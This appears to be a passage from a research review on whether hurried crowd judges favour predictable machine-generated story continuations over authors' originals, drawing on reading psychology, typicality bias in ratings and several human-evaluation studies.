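Nouns worked much better than pronouns. When a text mentioned a burglar and later called him "the criminal", the same readers at the same speed made the connection. They also became quicker to recognise "garage", a word that had appeared with the burglar in the first sentence. So in ordinary reading, people have a good chance of following a back-reference that names or describes its object, at least over two or three sentences, but they may miss one that relies on "he" or "it". McKoon warns against generalising the pronoun result, because writers seldom use a pronoun when two characters are equally prominent.

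An author may also have buried the detail that the reader needs to remember. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), people read a short text twice and had to spot a word that had changed. How much of a word's meaning they retained depended on whether the sentence put it in focus. Mystery writers use this when they mention a clue in a sentence that seems to be about something else. A reader who spots the clue later enjoys the surprise, but a crowd worker who missed it may think the ending makes no sense.

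### Reading that is good enough

People often settle for a rough understanding of even a single sentence. *Good enough representations in language comprehension* (2002), by Ferreira and colleagues, argued that readers sometimes process language only partially and end up with a different meaning from the one written. Paape (2024), in *How do linguistic illusions arise*, gives the example "The mother gave the candle the daughter". The sentence literally means that the candle receives the daughter, but many people understand it to mean that the daughter receives the candle, because that is more plausible.

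This has two explanations, with different consequences for a story judge. On the good-enough account, the reader never notices the problem. On the rational inference account, the reader treats the sentence as a slip and works out what the writer must have meant. Paape asked people on Prolific both whether they understood such sentences and whether the sentences were correct, which separates readers who miss an error from those who notice and repair it. He concludes that both processes occur, even within the same person, and that they compete.

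Careless reading and rational inference can both make judges too lenient toward a generated continuation, since one judge misses its contradiction and another explains it away. But rational inference could also help an original. A worker who does not remember a file mentioned in the scene may suppose that the author introduced it in a passage they read too quickly, and so accept the scene. The sentence experiments do not show how often people do this with stories, and people may do it less if they suspect that a machine wrote the passage.

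Ferreira and Patson (2007) add that a local interpretation can interfere with the global one. They also compare good-enough reading to the quick rules of thumb that people use to make decisions. A smooth link to the previous line could therefore keep the reader from noticing a poor fit with the whole story, as well as compensate for it.

### What skimming preserves

The readers discussed so far had seen every sentence. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne gave participants factual texts and only enough time to read half of each. Skimming a whole text improved memory for its important ideas, compared with reading half of it normally. It did not improve memory for less important details or for inferences from the text.

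These results suggest that someone with three minutes for a six-minute story would probably do better to skim it all than to read the first half carefully. If they carry over to fiction, a skimmer of *Great Expectations* would remember that a boy helped a convict but might well forget that he brought a file. Skimmers would then often catch later references to major events but usually miss those to small details. The comparison doesn't measure how much a skimmer loses relative to someone who reads the whole text. It is also harder to tell which parts of a story are important. A factual article usually signals its main points, but the significance of a file may become clear only forty chapters later.

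*Skim reading by satisficing* (2011), a later paper by the same researchers, used recordings of eye movements to examine how their participants had chosen what to read. It suggests that people read until they are learning too little that is new, then skip ahead. In a slow passage of fiction, readers who did this would skip the kind of paragraph in which an author might plant a detail that matters later.

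### Giving an answer that will do

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In an evaluation, it means giving an acceptable answer with the least effort. A worker who satisfices is not answering at random, and may read both continuations, find a real reason to prefer one, and stop there without learning whether the context would have overturned that reason.

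Some criteria take much longer to judge than others. At 260 words a minute, a worker can check the grammar of a 100-word continuation in about 23 seconds. Checking whether it fits a 5,000-word context takes another 19 minutes, and the requester can't tell from the answer whether the worker read the context. Most evaluation questions don't require deep processing, and according to the theory summarised in *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024), people process language deeply only if the task requires it.

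Changing the task can change how people read. According to Sonia, a researcher at the University of New Hampshire, Williams and colleagues (2018) asked readers three comprehension questions after each passage, and these readers immediately noticed a word that fit badly. Psychologists describe this as raising the coherence threshold, the point at which a reader is satisfied enough to move on.

### What judges of generated text look at

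If judges satisfice, they should rely on whatever they can see in the passage. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to guess whether people or machines had written passages, and to explain their answers. Each worker saw five stories, news articles or recipes of a little over 100 words. The machine-written ones came from either GPT-2 or GPT-3, its much larger 2020 successor.

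Workers correctly distinguished machine-written from human-written text 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, when guessing would give 50%. On stories alone, accuracy fell from 62% with GPT-2 to 48% with GPT-3. Workers were no less confident with GPT-3, choosing "definitely" for about half of their answers with each model. *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks* (2020) had reported that people struggled to pick out single machine-written sentences in short stories.

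The researchers labeled 150 of the explanations from the GPT-3 task. Of those labels, 47% concerned form, such as grammar, style and tone, and 25% concerned what the text meant. Spelling, grammar or punctuation came up in 45 of the 150 explanations, and one worker wrote that AI usually has terrible grammar, although GPT-3 rarely made such mistakes. Some workers took a formal tone or a spelling error as a sign of a human author, while others took the same feature as a sign of a machine.

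Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on new workers. One group read advice to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. A second practised on three passages and saw the correct answers with explanations. A third practised on pairs of human and machine texts. Only practice on single passages significantly improved overall accuracy, to 55%. Most of the gain came from stories, where accuracy rose by almost nine points, but the gain was not significant in any one category. The examples also got workers to comment more on content, so it is easier to change what people look at than to make them good at detecting machine text.

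The chance-level result is now mainly of historical interest. It concerns a 2020 model and workers who had seen little generated text, most of whom underestimated what a machine could write. Models have improved a great deal since, but readers have also had years to learn what generated text tends to look like. The workers were also guessing who wrote each passage rather than judging whether it was good, and they had no earlier text to remember, as they would when judging a continuation.

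The explanations remain more relevant because they show which features people use when nobody tells them what to look for. Fluency used to be a reasonable shortcut, since a model that wrote bad sentences usually wrote bad stories too. Clark and colleagues warned that newer models' errors are more often in content, such as inconsistencies with the context, which readers may miss when they read superficially. Once every candidate is grammatical, a hurried judge has to choose by another surface feature, and ease of reading can make a passage more likeable.

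### When even a paragraph was too hard

In the infilling study by Ippolito and colleagues, workers scored little better than chance on the check questions, although the whole paragraph was on the screen. The researchers chose children's books, hoping that simple prose would make mistakes quick to spot. Workers only had to pick which highlighted passage, 15 to 30 word pieces long, seemed more on-topic, exciting or coherent.

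Some of the models' mistakes were obvious from a single sentence. In one example, a giant with an iron club has a horse, and a model writes that the horse he "rode was a man of about thirty-five years of age". The paper does not report how workers did on this example or give an exact score for the check questions, so a modest preference for the original could have gone undetected.

Not reading is only one possible reason the workers guessed. The books dated from 1863 to 1921, and the two experts who replaced the workers were used to old-fashioned English and knew the mistakes language models tend to make. The paragraphs also began and ended at arbitrary points. Even workers who read every word might have found the author's version strange. Nothing in the study suggests that they systematically preferred the models' text.

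### A confident tone hides errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that raters' errors did lean in one direction. They hired native English speakers with perfect approval ratings on Prolific to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group marked whether each text contained particular errors, including false statements and "inconsistency", meaning that the text misrepresented information in the request. A summary that misrepresents its article is the closest equivalent in this study to a continuation that contradicts the story.

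The researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while false statements and inconsistencies lowered it much less. An evaluation that collects only an overall preference could therefore miss a model that often gets its source wrong.

The researchers then told the models to write either cautiously or with authority, without telling the judges. They carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate how many errors there really were. Crowd workers found too few false statements and inconsistencies overall, and missed more of them when the text sounded authoritative. In the cautious texts, workers reported more false statements than in texts written without either instruction, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and claimed less.

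Overall scores also rose with perceived assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. This alone does not show that an assertive tone raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, although the researchers knew what they were testing and so were not strictly neutral.

These models are also old now, but the finding is about how people read, and there is no obvious reason a better model would fix the problem. It is less certain whether the finding applies to fiction, because a story has no exact counterpart to an authoritative product description. The nearest may be a continuation that moves on smoothly and shows no uncertainty about earlier events, which could make a reader less inclined to check it against the context.

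To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers in this study sometimes paired a normal answer with one that the same model had written for a different request. Workers gave the misplaced answer the lower score more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as containing more false statements and more internal contradictions, which don't depend on the request. Once they had decided that an answer was bad, they apparently saw other faults in it, much as the STORIUM workers seemed to rate every criterion from a single impression. A check this easy can identify people who are not reading at all, but the workers who passed it still overlooked errors in confidently written answers.

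## Why might a predictable continuation beat the original?

Even without remembering the story, a hurried judge can check how naturally a passage follows from the lines just before it. A language model makes this idea precise by assigning a probability to every possible continuation of a text. A continuation's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so predictable text has low surprisal.

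### What the earlier text is worth

Split the context into a near part, the last page or so, and a far part, everything before it. For a continuation y, the value of the far part is the amount by which it raises the log-probability:

value of the far part = log p(y | far, near) − log p(y | near)

To measure how much a passage depends on the earlier story, take its log probability given the whole story and subtract its log probability given only the last page. The difference, called conditional pointwise mutual information, is high for a back-reference, which is unlikely given the last page alone but likely given the whole story. It is near zero for a passage that simply carries on from the last page, and negative for one that contradicts an early chapter. A worker who skimmed can judge only how likely the passage is given the last page. *Coherence boosting* (Malkin, Wang and Jojic, 2021)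 used this measure and related scores to make models give more weight to distant words.

An invented example shows how a choice can reverse. Early in a story, a woman who is about to flee her country sews her mother's ring into the hem of her coat. Several thousand words later she stands at a ticket window, and the clerk names a fare she cannot pay. The author's next sentence is "She took off her coat and asked whether he had a pair of scissors." A model offers "She counted her coins again and asked him whether there was a cheaper train." Both have 14 words, which keeps the comparison fair, since each extra word lowers the log-probability. Suppose they score as follows, in natural logarithms:

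| Continuation | Given the near part | Given everything | Value of the far part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (scissors) | −60 | −35 | +25 |
| Generated (cheaper train) | −40 | −42 | −2 |

A reader who has only the scene at the window finds the cheaper train more predictable than the scissors by 20 points, while one who remembers the ring finds the scissors more predictable by 7. The far part of the story lowers the train's score by 2 points because anyone who remembers the ring expects the woman to use it.

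The order reverses only if the original trails on the near part alone, and by less than the advantage the far part gives it. Here it trails by 20, and the far part gives it an advantage of 25 − (−2) = 27. An author can prevent the reversal with a reminder. If the woman feels a hard lump in her hem as she reaches the window, the near part already points to the scissors, and the −60 might become −38.

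Most readers remember some of the context but not all of it. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) defines lossy-context surprisal as the surprisal of a word given what remains of the context after a "noise function" has deleted some of it. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) explains that Futrell and colleagues, who proposed the measure in 2020, averaged over the different memories a reader might have. Suppose a reader remembers the far part with probability r and otherwise has only the near part. The original's average log-probability is then −60 + 25r, and the rival's is −40 − 2r. These are equal when r is 20/27, or about 0.74, so even a reader with a 70% chance of remembering the ring would, on average, find the cheaper train more predictable.

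Readers do depend on the far part in this way for at least some words. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, collected story passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from its last sentence alone. They selected the passages for this property, so the dataset shows that such words exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

### Why ease might pass for quality

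Predictability matters to an evaluation only if people like what they can predict. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects several reasons psychologists have proposed for why they might.

Processing fluency is how easily people take something in. They tend to attribute that ease to the thing itself, so they judge text that reads smoothly to be truer and better. Mere exposure, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968, is people's tendency to like things they have encountered before. Schema congruity is the idea that people examine information less critically when it matches what they expect.

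Mere exposure should make readers favour stock phrases and familiar turns of plot, even if they remember every chapter. Fluency, however, depends on what the reader has in mind. Someone who has forgotten the ring will find the scissors hard to make sense of, while someone who remembers it will understand them easily and may also enjoy having made the connection. Fluency could therefore lead skimmers to prefer the generated sentence and close readers to prefer the original.

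### Typicality bias in people's ratings

Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why chatbots give the same few answers again and again, such as the same joke about coffee. They suspected the people whose ratings developers use to train the models. Their hypothesis is typicality bias, a tendency to rate more predictable text higher when its quality in other respects is equal. They model the reward r that answer y earns for request x as a sum of three terms:

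r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here q is how well the answer does its job, and ε is noise that depends only on the request. The middle term contains π_ref(y | x), the probability of the answer under a base model, which was trained to predict text but not trained on ratings. This probability serves as a measure of how typical the answer is. The weight α is the strength of the bias. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

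To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, as rated, with both answers in a pair responding to the same request. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to convert a difference in scores into the odds that one item beats another. Here, the log-odds that raters found the first answer more helpful equal α times the difference in average log-probability.

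The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of winning of an equally typical one, which means it won about 59% of the time instead of 50%. The weights were slightly smaller, at 0.46 and 0.49, when estimated from all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

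The invented example illustrates what such a weight could do, if each word counts as one token and the two sentences are otherwise equally good. For the skimmer, the train is more predictable by 20/14 = 1.43 per word. Multiplying by 0.57 gives log-odds of 0.81, so the skimmer picks the train 69% of the time. For the close reader, the scissors are more predictable by 0.5 per word, so the close reader picks them 57% of the time. With these rates in the mixing formula from the first section, the original falls behind once skimmers supply about 27% of the judgments. Karpinska and colleagues discarded a much larger share of ratings as too fast, 42% on average.

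This calculation shows that a modest bias is enough for a reversal, but it doesn't show how often reversals happen. The skimmer's gap of 1.43 is more than twice the standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs (about 0.6), so the estimate extrapolates beyond most of the data it is based on. The 57% also leaves out anything a close reader might like about the scissors besides their predictability.

### How such ratings could shape a model

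Developers use ratings like these in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model so that its answers earn higher rewards. To keep the model from drifting too far from the base model, the usual method subtracts a penalty. It looks for the model π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β sets how much that movement costs. The best possible π has a known form:

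π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Zhang and colleagues insert their reward equation here. The noise is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels. The typicality term becomes exp(α log π_ref / β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β, and it combines with the π_ref already in the formula:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(q(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

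Whenever α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and raising probabilities to the power γ widens the gaps between them. Suppose the base model gives three equally good continuations probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 2. Squaring these and rescaling them to add up to one gives 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. As γ grows, the first continuation's probability approaches 100%. This matters most in tasks such as fiction, where many answers are about equally good, because q does not separate them and typicality determines which one is most likely.

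The derivation gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 are for the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total, so 0.57 cannot go directly into the formula for γ.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tracked how training changes a model's stories. The researchers took two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had the model from each stage of training write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. To avoid having a model score its own writing, they measured surprisal with the base model of the other family. After training, OLMo-2's stories were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token than its base model's, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising.

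Training therefore makes these models' stories more predictable, but the timing does not fit the derivation well. Almost all of the drop came in the first stage, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Typicality bias should have its effect in the next stage, when they learned from preferences between answers, but the drop shrank slightly there, from 9.2% to 7.0% for OLMo-2 and from 24.9% to 24.0% for Zephyr. The preference stage did change the writing in some way, because each family's stories became more predictable to that family's own fully trained model. But imitation accounts for the added predictability that a reader from outside the family would see.

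### Does the bias carry over to stories?

The HelpSteer raters judged answers to requests. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle wants the expected answer, but someone reading a story may want to be surprised, so the weight for fiction could be smaller than 0.57, or even negative.

Two equally correct answers may also differ in quality, because one may be clearer, better organised or more complete. If base models also find clear writing more probable, part of the estimated weight reflects a preference for clarity. Zhang and colleagues looked at four more datasets, and the preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. However, most of those datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so the preferred answers may have been more correct as well as clearer. In one dataset, GPT-4 rather than people chose the preferred answers.

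*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence closer to fiction. In the study, 146 Mechanical Turk workers rated short GPT-2 continuations that ranged from very improbable to very probable. Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58, then fell. The researchers call this fall the likelihood trap. The continuations were 30 tokens long, so the turning point is about −1.9 per token.

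The trap may reflect workers' dislike of repetition rather than of predictable text. GPT-2's most probable passages tended to repeat themselves, often copying the opening word for word, which current models seldom do. Over the rest of the range, the workers preferred more probable text, partly because the least probable passages were gibberish. The study did not isolate the comparison between sensible, predictable passages and sensible, surprising ones, which is the one that matters here.

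*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) reports Prolific workers' ratings of fluency and naturalness for stories that people and GPT-2 wrote from WritingPrompts prompts. The human stories and the best-rated generated ones tended to have a surprisal close to the model's entropy, which is the average surprisal of text drawn at random from the model. The worst-rated stories were often far more predictable than that. Across the evaluations of stories and news summaries, the human text came first in 47% of cases and tied for first in another 16%.

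In that test, the most predictable text lost. Several of the methods that produced it search for highly probable sequences, which leads GPT-2 to repeat itself, so the same doubt applies. The prompts were also only a line or two long, so readers had no distant earlier text to forget. Together the two studies rule out the idea that more predictable text is always better. People could still prefer a moderately predictable continuation to an original that seems unconnected to the story so far.

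### How predictable are human and generated stories?

For the argument to work, generated continuations must also be more predictable than originals, and several measurements agree that they usually are.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compared human text with text generated by beam search, a method that tries to find the most probable sequence of words. The beam search text had a much higher probability per token than the human text, which seldom stays predictable for several words in a row. The paper's explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which hold that people avoid stating the obvious.

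The most probable text would be unusual even if the model were perfect. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it would surprise anyone who saw it. A typical sequence has about 60 heads and 40 tails. A story that always takes the most likely option is unusual in the same way, because real stories contain some unlikely turns.

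Story generators usually avoid this extreme by drawing each token at random, but they often exclude the least likely tokens first. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) ran human-written text through five open models to measure what such cut-offs exclude. In fiction, keeping only the ten most likely tokens would have ruled out 18.1% of the tokens that the human writers used. Keeping the 50 most likely would have ruled out 8.0%, and nucleus sampling with a 90% threshold 7.4%. Most of the human choices were ordinary, with a median rank of first or second. A separate analysis with GPT-2 found that the cut-offs were most likely to exclude content words, such as nouns.

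If a generator's input were only the scene at the ticket window, the cut-off might well exclude "scissors". But if the input is the whole story, it includes the ring, which could make "scissors" likely enough to keep. The cut-off can therefore exclude human words that are not back-references, and it does not necessarily exclude those that are.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared human sentences with generated ones, using short fiction that *The New Yorker* published from 2010 to 2019 and a collection of stories from writing workshops. At each sentence, a model received everything before it and wrote a continuation of the same length. Sui then computed the surprisal of both versions under the same model. The human sentences were typically two to four times as surprising, even though the models sampled without a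 cut-off.

The gap was usually wider after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. For the *New Yorker* stories, it grew from 2.21 to 3.90 times with Gemma-3-4B but hardly changed with Llama-3.1-8B (2.17 and 2.13). Part of the gap may come from the method, because each model scored its own writing, though Sui reports that a check with a separate scoring model supported the design.

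Sui also tested whether surprising sentences are better. A model trained on experts' preferences rated them slightly higher, with an average correlation between surprise and quality of 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for generated text. Correlations this small account for only about 1% of the variation in quality scores, so they give little reason to think that readers would rate the human sentences higher for being surprising.

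Surprisal measures how unexpected the next few words are, but a story can have surprising sentences throughout and still have a predictable plot. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how predictable the plot is. At points throughout a story, a model (Qwen3-32B) reads the text so far and writes 100 guesses at the ending. A second, smaller model checks each guess against what happens. The story's score at that point is the share of wrong guesses, which the researchers treat as a measure of narrative tension.

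| Stories | Wrong guesses, whole story | Wrong guesses, last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Writing-workshop stories | 69.3% | 31.1% |
| StoryStar, an amateur site | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| Ten leading models | 63.0% | 21.5% |

The averages over the whole story are fairly close, but the difference is large near the end. With at least 80% of the text revealed, the guesses usually matched the endings of generated stories but still missed most of the endings in *The New Yorker*.

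A language model made the guesses, and it may guess other models' plots more easily than a person would. Five expert annotators' tension ratings for six generated stories had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the scores, but six stories are too few to establish much. The checking model agreed with the majority of three annotators on 68.3% of individual guesses, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (70.5%).

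Models can also be made to write less predictably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, was made to plan each scene in detail before writing, including what to hold back from the reader. With this planning, wrong guesses rose from 60.6% to 74.9% over the whole story and from 13.7% to 34.0% near the end.

These guesses are based on the whole text so far, so they correspond to the guesses of a reader who remembers everything. If close readers value tension, the results favour the human stories. But the results do not show that those stories contain more back-references, which should make later events easier for such a reader to guess. For example, a reader who remembers that a woman has a ring in her hem should find it easier to guess how she will pay for her ticket.

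### Do generators use the distant text?

Skimming alone would favour a generated continuation over the original only if generators use text from far back in the story less than authors do. If both continuations depend on that text equally, a reader who skims it loses as much from one as from the other.

Predicting the next word usually requires only the most recent text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models long documents, including book chapters, and measured how much of the most recent text they needed to predict the next token correctly and confidently. In 75% to 80% of cases, the last 96 tokens, roughly 70 words, were enough. This count includes only tokens the model predicted correctly with the full text, so it may leave out the hard cases in which distant text matters most. Still, the result suggests that a worker who has read only the last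 paragraph can follow most of what comes next, which makes skimming hard to notice, even for the person doing it.

Models benefit from distant text when they have it. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that a longer context improved the prediction of content words most. By contrast, they say, people rarely remember or use very distant information when they read and write, except for foreshadowing. Many of the back-references at issue here are examples of foreshadowing.

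Whitammer and colleagues came closest to using the far/near formula to compare the two kinds of text. They had GPT-2 continue 5,000 web articles from the first sentence, for up to 200 tokens. They counted "long-dependent" tokens, those with a probability of at least 20% given the full text but under 5% given only the previous 20 tokens.

| Source of the text | Long-dependent tokens |
|---|---|
| Human authors | 4.03% |
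| GPT-2, plain random sampling | 3.28% |
| GPT-2, nucleus sampling (95%) | 3.62% |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.9 | 4.15% |

Temperature 0.9 makes likely words somewhat likelier without excluding any. At that setting, even GPT-2 used slightly more words that depended on distant text than people did. In a separate test on the LAMBADA passages, larger models needed less correction for their reliance on nearby text. Human authors therefore may not have an advantage in using distant text, especially over current models. But the 20-token cutoff for "distant" is only about a sentence, and no distant word in this experiment was more than a paragraph or two away. The count also does not distinguish repeating a name from bringing back an object introduced earlier for later use.

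Sui also computed how much the preceding story raised each sentence's log-probability compared with having no context. The increase was larger for generated sentences than for authors' sentences, with every model and in both collections. This is weak evidence that models rely on the context more than authors do. The comparison leaves the formula's near part empty, so a sentence that merely follows from the previous line scores as well as one that draws on the first page. It also favors a model's own sentences, because the model chose them using the context. On average, they must therefore be more probable with the context than without it, which is not guaranteed for an author's sentences.

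A direct test would compute the value of the far part for the original and generated continuations of the same long stories, using a model that wrote none of them. If the generated continuations scored as high as the originals, this would rule out the most distinctive cause of the reversal. A worker who had forgotten the ring would find the scissors just as puzzling in a generated continuation that returned to the ring as in the original.

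## Have judges preferred generated continuations to originals?

If skimming can lead people to rank a generated continuation above the original, the few studies that let people judge both should show it. Wilmot and Keller ran the Edinburgh ranking test, and Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata compared next chapters of novels in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*. In *The Next Chapter*, Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) had people rate human writing and text by GPT-3. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) did the same with two much more recent models in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*.

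| Study | What judges had to go on | Judges | Generator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmot and Keller | A prompt and 20 sentences | Mechanical Turk workers | Four systems built on GPT-2 | Workers ranked the original first |
| Gurung and Lapata | Summaries of a novel and its latest chapter | Prolific workers employed in creative writing | Qwen 2.5, with 3 or 7 billion parameters | Judges almost always chose the original |
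| Xie and colleagues | One sentence, a prompt or a headline | Mechanical Turk workers and university volunteers | GPT-3 | GPT-3 mostly level or ahead |
| Li and colleagues | The opening of a short story or comedy routine | Paid native English speakers | GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-27B | No significant differences |

Judges clearly preferred the originals only when the alternatives came from weak generators. All the clear preferences for generated text over human writing involved texts so short that no judge would have forgotten the beginning.

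### Originals against weak generators

Wilmot and Keller's workers had little to read. One of the two openings printed in the paper runs to about 250 words with its prompt, which takes about a minute to read. The researchers admitted only workers with Amazon's "Master" label, an approval rate above 98% and at least 2,000 accepted tasks. They still rejected 22% of the first submissions, which they identified mainly by looking for reasons like "bad" or "liked best". They paid $1 for a task they expected to take ten minutes.

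Even a worker who had read only the last sentence of the opening would probably have picked the original. In that sentence, a creature's blood evaporates into black smoke. The original continues with more horrors rushing at Jingles. GPT-2 starts with flecks of black smoke and then turns to a man called Omar, who has killed a magician and wants to kill the Red Knight. Another system's continuation breaks off for a note about where the story's title came from. The worry is about generated text that follows smoothly from the last few lines, which neither of these generated passages does.

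The other printed example does contain a back-reference. A detective is questioning Mrs Everson about her husband's death, and a voice from the wall keeps interrupting. In the original continuation the voice screams at her, she recognises it, and she shouts "Dave". To understand this, a reader has to know that her dead husband is haunting her, but that is already in the prompt, so they are unlikely to have forgotten it.

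The size of the study is also unclear. The main text gives 50 stories, but the appendix mentions five titles with five judges each, so the result is based on either 250 rankings or 25.

Of the four studies, only Gurung and Lapata's used long works, and its judges did not have to read a whole one. The books were novels from 2024 or later, averaging 139,000 tokens, and the four in the test set included Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*. Judges received a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the chapters so far, descriptions of three main characters, the full previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. They compared two versions of the next chapter on plot, characters, creativity, development, language and overall preference.

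In the first trials, judges "almost exclusively preferred" the originals to generated chapters. An appendix uses "always" instead of "almost exclusively", and neither passage gives figures. The researchers concluded that they would learn nothing from further comparisons with the originals, so the main study compared models only with each other.

Judges in that main study had a lot to read, even though the story was condensed. The background material averaged about 6,200 tokens, or perhaps 4,600 words, and the two generated chapters added about 3,000 words. Reading all of this takes 29 minutes at a normal speed of 260 words a minute. Judges spent an average of 30 minutes on each comparison, including the time to choose and write down their reasons, so many must have read faster than normal or skipped something. The researchers required at least 50 minutes for every three comparisons, but someone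 who just met that limit had time to read only a little more than half of the text at normal speed. Judges earned £14 for three comparisons, an estimated £9.33 an hour.

If the first trials used the same material, their outcome is some evidence against the worry, because the judges chose the author's chapter even though they usually could not have recognised the small details it returned to. Their summary of all the earlier chapters was about 500 words long, and a summary that short would seldom include a detail such as a ring sewn into a coat.

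However, the generated chapters came from small models. One version, trained directly on the text of the novels, repeated itself so badly that the researchers cut off its output automatically. The originals were also probably easy to pick out. When three judges compared chapters from two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, they agreed little about overall quality (kappa 0.21), yet nearly all chose the original when it was an option. This suggests that the original was clearly better even to judges who didn't know chapter one.

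The synopsis may also have helped the original. It summarised the author's chapter, so only that chapter was certain to match it, although the generators worked from it too. Some judges may have recognised the books, which the researchers chose partly for their popularity.

### How cutting a story can make it lose

Xie and colleagues used the first large version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and showed it two or three examples of each kind of text. GPT-3 wrote the last four sentences of five-sentence everyday stories, wrote stories for WritingPrompts prompts, and wrote news articles for CNN headlines. Only the first task is strictly a continuation. In the other two, GPT-3 and the human author both started from about a line of text.

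Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each text from 1 to 5. There were 20 starting points for each kind of text. Fourteen doctoral students and one staff member then rated texts from 20 new starting points of each kind. The table gives the average ratings on three of the five criteria, first for human writing and then for GPT-3.

| Texts and judges | Coherence | Relatedness to the starting point | Interest |
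|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories, workers | 4.58 / 4.43 | 4.42 / 4.37 | 3.77 / 3.57 |
| Everyday stories, volunteers | 4.38 / 4.73 | 4.22 / 4.50 | 3.18 / 3.37 |
| WritingPrompts, workers | 4.22 / 4.67 | 3.05 / 4.28 | 2.97 / 3.47 |
| WritingPrompts, volunteers | 4.07 / 4.65 | 3.73 / 4.08 | 3.78 / 3.82 |
| News, workers | 4.10 / 4.52 | 4.23 / 4.58 | 3.72 / 3.20 |
| News, volunteers | 4.00 / 4.33 | 4.35 / 4.48 | 3.22 / 3.45 |

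Workers saw no significant difference between GPT-3 and the human authors in the everyday stories. In the WritingPrompts stories, they rated GPT-3 significantly higher on all five criteria, including fluency and logic. Of the results in the four studies, this comes closest to showing that judges prefer generated continuations to originals, but the comparison was unfair to the human authors.

A WritingPrompts story has about 50 sentences, and Xie and colleagues kept only the first ten, so judges saw roughly a fifth of a typical story. GPT-3's texts averaged about 120 words and could be complete stories. The judges were therefore often comparing the opening of a human-written story with a complete generated one. The researchers point out that a story that stops abruptly may lack a proper conclusion and score lower as a result.

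The cut can also explain why the workers' largest gap was in relatedness, since many authors take a page to reach the idea in the prompt. The prompt for the story about Mrs Everson calls for a woman who investigates her husband's murder with vague help from his ghost. About ten sentences in, she is still answering the detective's first questions, and the ghost has spoken two words. Someone who saw only that much could fairly say the story has little to do with its prompt.

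For the news articles, length may have mattered more. The human articles averaged 499 words, or nearly two minutes of reading, while GPT-3's averaged 147 words, or 34 seconds. The researchers suggest that the shorter articles scored better because they were easier to read. Workers still found the human articles more interesting, by about half a point. GPT-3 also had the advantage of retelling real news. The researchers checked ten of its articles by hand and found that seven did this, mostly with the correct names and details. Of ten WritingPrompts stories, only one resembled something they could find online.

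Haste is a poor explanation for these results. The fee for WritingPrompts allowed about two minutes per story, and the texts take around 35 seconds to read. Workers may not have used that time, but the volunteers also rated GPT-3 higher, significantly so on coherence, fluency and logic. The volunteers rated the cut stories more favorably than the workers did, especially on interest, though they read different ones. A missing ending also counts against the human author when the judge reads closely, since a careful reader is, if anything, more likely to notice the omission.

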